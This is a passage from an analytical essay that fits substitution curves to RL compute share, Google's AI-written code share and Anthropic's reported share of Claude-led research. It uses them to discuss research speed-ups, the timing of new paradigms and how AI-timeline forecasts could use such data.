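In the early-2026 forecast, time horizons grow more slowly once RL takes up much of the compute budget. The doubling time gradually returns from three and a half months to the old seven, in 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster pace would leave horizons about 11 times longer than they would be on the old trend. Under the forecast, this is a one-off gain, much like the boost from a rising share of compute.

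METR's later estimates don't show whether the slowdown happened. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. By May, the longest horizon would have reached 16 hours if it doubled every seven months, or 22 hours if it doubled every three and a half months. METR's estimate for Mythos that month was "at least 16 hours", which is consistent with both rates.

The scores on Anthropic's index and OpenAI's internal tasks are mostly evidence against a slowdown, though Naam's 80% horizons are an exception. But the forecast runs until 2027, so it hasn't failed yet.

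Even if there was no slowdown, that wouldn't refute the reasoning about shares, because RL's share may have stayed small. Public evidence on that share is thin. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, but Epoch AI describes xAI's public statements about Grok 4's training as often vague. Better algorithms could also have made up the difference. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, RL has probably become substantially more efficient since o1 and o3. If each unit of RL compute achieves twice as much every year, a fourfold annual increase in compute has the same effect as an eightfold increase at constant efficiency.

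A proper test would need RL's share of compute and the scores for several successive models from one developer. The argument would look strong if capability growth slowed as the share levelled off, and if this happened at more than one company. A slowdown alone could have many other causes.

### AI-written code

AI is also replacing people in some of the work of developing AI. This is a separate substitution, with human labor as the old technology, and it could affect the frontier much more than switching training methods would.

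Google has given three figures for the share of its new code that AI writes: 25% in October 2024, 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. The logits are −1.10, 0 and 1.10. The two steps are equal, but the first took about a year and the second about six months, so k doubled from roughly 1.1 to 2.2. At the slower rate, the share would reach 84% in October 2026 and 90% in April 2027. At the faster rate, it would reach 90% and 96%. (The share also rose by 25 percentage points each time, and a straight line at the latest pace would hit 100% in October 2026. Shares near 50% are poor at distinguishing a logistic curve from a straight line.)

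The upward bend in the logit could come from AI systems getting better while programmers were adopting them. It could also come from the way Google counts AI-written code. If an engineer rewrites half of a function that an AI system drafted, someone has to decide how to count it. Google also chooses when to publish a figure, and because it sells AI tools, it has little reason to publish a disappointing one.

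A more basic difficulty is that the AI share of code can rise without people writing any less. If engineers still write 100 lines a day and AI adds another 300, the AI share is 75%. The Fisher–Pry model describes one thing replacing another, and some of the AI-written code probably replaces nothing. To distinguish replacement from addition, one would need to know how much code people at Google wrote in 2024 and how much they write now, as well as the percentages.

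### AI-led research

Anthropic's figures are more relevant to the pace of progress. In September 2026, the company reported that its Claude models, supervised by people, "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

A rise from 1% to 26% in six months gives a k of 7.1 and a takeover time of a little over seven months. That is faster than any other takeover considered so far, including the spread of reasoning models on OpenRouter. The February share was below 1%, so the true k on a logistic curve would be higher.

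The table extends three curves through 1% in February and 26% in August.

| Curve | November 2026 | February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling of 100% | 67% | 92% |
| Gompertz, ceiling of 100% | 48% | 67% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 50% | 44% | 49% |

All three forecasts fit both readings exactly, and the February reading also falls in the start-up period. The next one or two figures from Anthropic will therefore help far more in choosing between the forecasts than any analysis of the existing readings. A share below 50% in February 2027 would rule out the ordinary logistic forecast, and a share above 85% would rule out the other two.

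Better models alone probably don't explain such a fast rise. Suppose Claude leads every task below a certain length, and that limit rises with METR's time horizon. The horizon doubles every 131 days, so it grows only 3.3-fold during a takeover of seven and a half months. For the share to go from 10% to 90% in that time, most of Anthropic's research tasks would have to be within about a factor of three of one another in length, and they surely vary more than that. So either researchers also became much more willing to hand over work they could have handed over before, or the measure reflects something other than ability. The same calculation for Google's code, with its average k of about 1.5, gives a spread of more than 300-fold, which is much easier to believe.

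The measure itself may be unreliable. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to rate who led the work. If a newer model made the later ratings, part of the rise could come from the change of rater. Outsiders can't repeat the ratings, and "led" is ambiguous, because a person who sets the question and rejects three bad plans may reasonably think that they led the project.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments watch this kind of indicator. They suggest that if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise any scenario that assumes a long wait for advanced AI. Anthropic's share passes 50% in October 2026 on the ordinary logistic curve. But leading a project under supervision is not the same as substantially automating it, and a trigger like this won't be much use until companies agree on what counts as substantial automation.

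### From share of work to speed

How much faster does research go when AI does part of it? Suppose AI does a fraction a of the work that people used to do, at no cost in their time, and people spend all the time they save on the rest. Output rises by a factor of 1/(1−a). If a follows a logistic curve with midpoint t0, this factor is

1 + e^(k(t−t0))

The automated share of the work flattens as it approaches 100%, but the speed-up keeps growing exponentially because it depends on how much work is left for people. Going from 90% to 99% cuts that remaining work from 10% to 1%, which multiplies the speed by ten, although the same step hardly changed average capability.

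That result holds only if the ceiling is 100% and work done by AI takes no human time. The last column instead assumes that supervising AI takes a fifth as long as doing the work.

| Share of work done by AI | Speed-up, no supervision | Speed-up with supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 2.5 times |
| 92% | 12.5 times | 3.8 times |
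| 99% | 100 times | 4.8 times |

With supervision, the speed-up cannot exceed fivefold. Waiting for experiments also limits the speed-up. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for training runs, eliminating all the human work only doubles its pace, unless AI can also reduce the number of runs needed.

The share also has to be measured in people's time. If the 26% at Anthropic counts projects, and Claude leads the short ones, it might represent only 10% of the hours, for a speed-up of 1.1 times. Similarly, an engineer who spends a fifth of the day writing code and hands over three quarters of that writing saves 15% of the day and becomes 1.2 times as productive. At today's reported shares, then, the effect on the pace of research could be small or considerable. The last few percent of the takeover matter far more than the midpoint, but substitution data are least informative near the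 end, because a small error in a share of 97% is a large error in the remaining 3%.

### When will the next paradigm come?

None of this gives a date for the next paradigm. Until that paradigm has a few percent of the market, its share is too small to fit a useful curve. The parameters of the previous takeover don't help, because they describe how one existing technology replaced another.

One could estimate when the next new method will arrive from the waits between earlier ones. Deep learning broke through in 2012, the transformer appeared in 2017 and the first widely adopted reasoning model in late 2024, which gives waits of about five and seven years. If arrivals are random with an average wait of six years, there is a 39% chance of another one within three years. But two waits are too few to estimate the average precisely. At the usual 95% level, they are compatible with an average wait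 of anything from 2 to 50 years, which puts the chance of an arrival within three years anywhere from 75% to 6%. The choice of events is also debatable, since the transformer is a design within deep learning, and excluding it leaves a single wait of twelve years.

A new method's early share also gives little warning. If reasoning models had 5% of OpenRouter's tokens early in 2025, a forecaster who recognised the takeover then had about nine months before they reached half. The performance gains came even earlier. o1 was already far better than its predecessors at competition mathematics when almost nobody was using it.

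Much of the disagreement about AI timelines is about this missing date. Sarma and colleagues describe "scaling maximalists", experts who expect more compute and AI-assisted research to produce human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s without a new paradigm. Another group thinks deep learning needs substantial new ideas first. Its members give dates from the 2030s to the 2050s or later, depending largely on how new they think the ideas must be. Yann LeCun, for instance, argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. Data on how fast past methods took over can't show whether a new one is necessary or when someone will find it.

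### How forecasts could use substitution data

Published forecasts deal with the missing date in different ways. Trend extrapolation, the method behind most uses of METR's chart, extends past growth without modeling its causes. Sarma and colleagues point out that it can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. If a trend spans several methods, its slope already reflects the arrival of each one, so extending it assumes that new methods will keep coming about as often and help about as much.

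Substitution data could show a forecaster which part of the trend is temporary. One claim is that RL's rising share cut the horizon's doubling time from seven months to three and a half. At the faster pace, the horizon would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to a working month (about 167 hours) in the spring of 2027. If the boost had already ended, it would reach that length in the spring of 2028. Knowing RL's share would help a forecaster choose between those dates, but developers don't publish it.

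Other forecasts model the inputs explicitly. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model used various estimates of the compute a human brain uses to forecast when developers could afford that much, and gave a median date of around 2050. Updated versions give dates nearer 2030. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. According to Sarma and colleagues, its results depend mostly on how fast AI can replace human researchers and how far the replacement can go. Those two assumptions correspond to the k and the ceiling of a substitution curve. A few years of figures like Anthropic's could therefore replace guesses in the most sensitive part of the model, if they were measured in hours of work and checked by outsiders. The figures would not test the model's other main assumption, that the methods needed to use the compute will be available by the time the compute is.

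Of these approaches, only expert judgement can account for an unprecedented idea, because people can form a view about research that hasn't produced any data. It is also very sensitive to wording. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in a 2022 survey. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus moved even further, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although its definition of general AI is less demanding than most.

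Experts have no track record of forecasting general AI, because it hasn't happened, but they can be tested on how much work AI will take over in the near term. A survey could ask what share of its research Anthropic will report that Claude leads in February 2027, or what share of Google's code AI will write, and score the answers a few months later. The scores would help show whose forecasts of adoption to trust. They would be a weaker guide to who can foresee a new paradigm because, as Sarma and colleagues caution, skill at short-term questions may not carry over to events without precedent.
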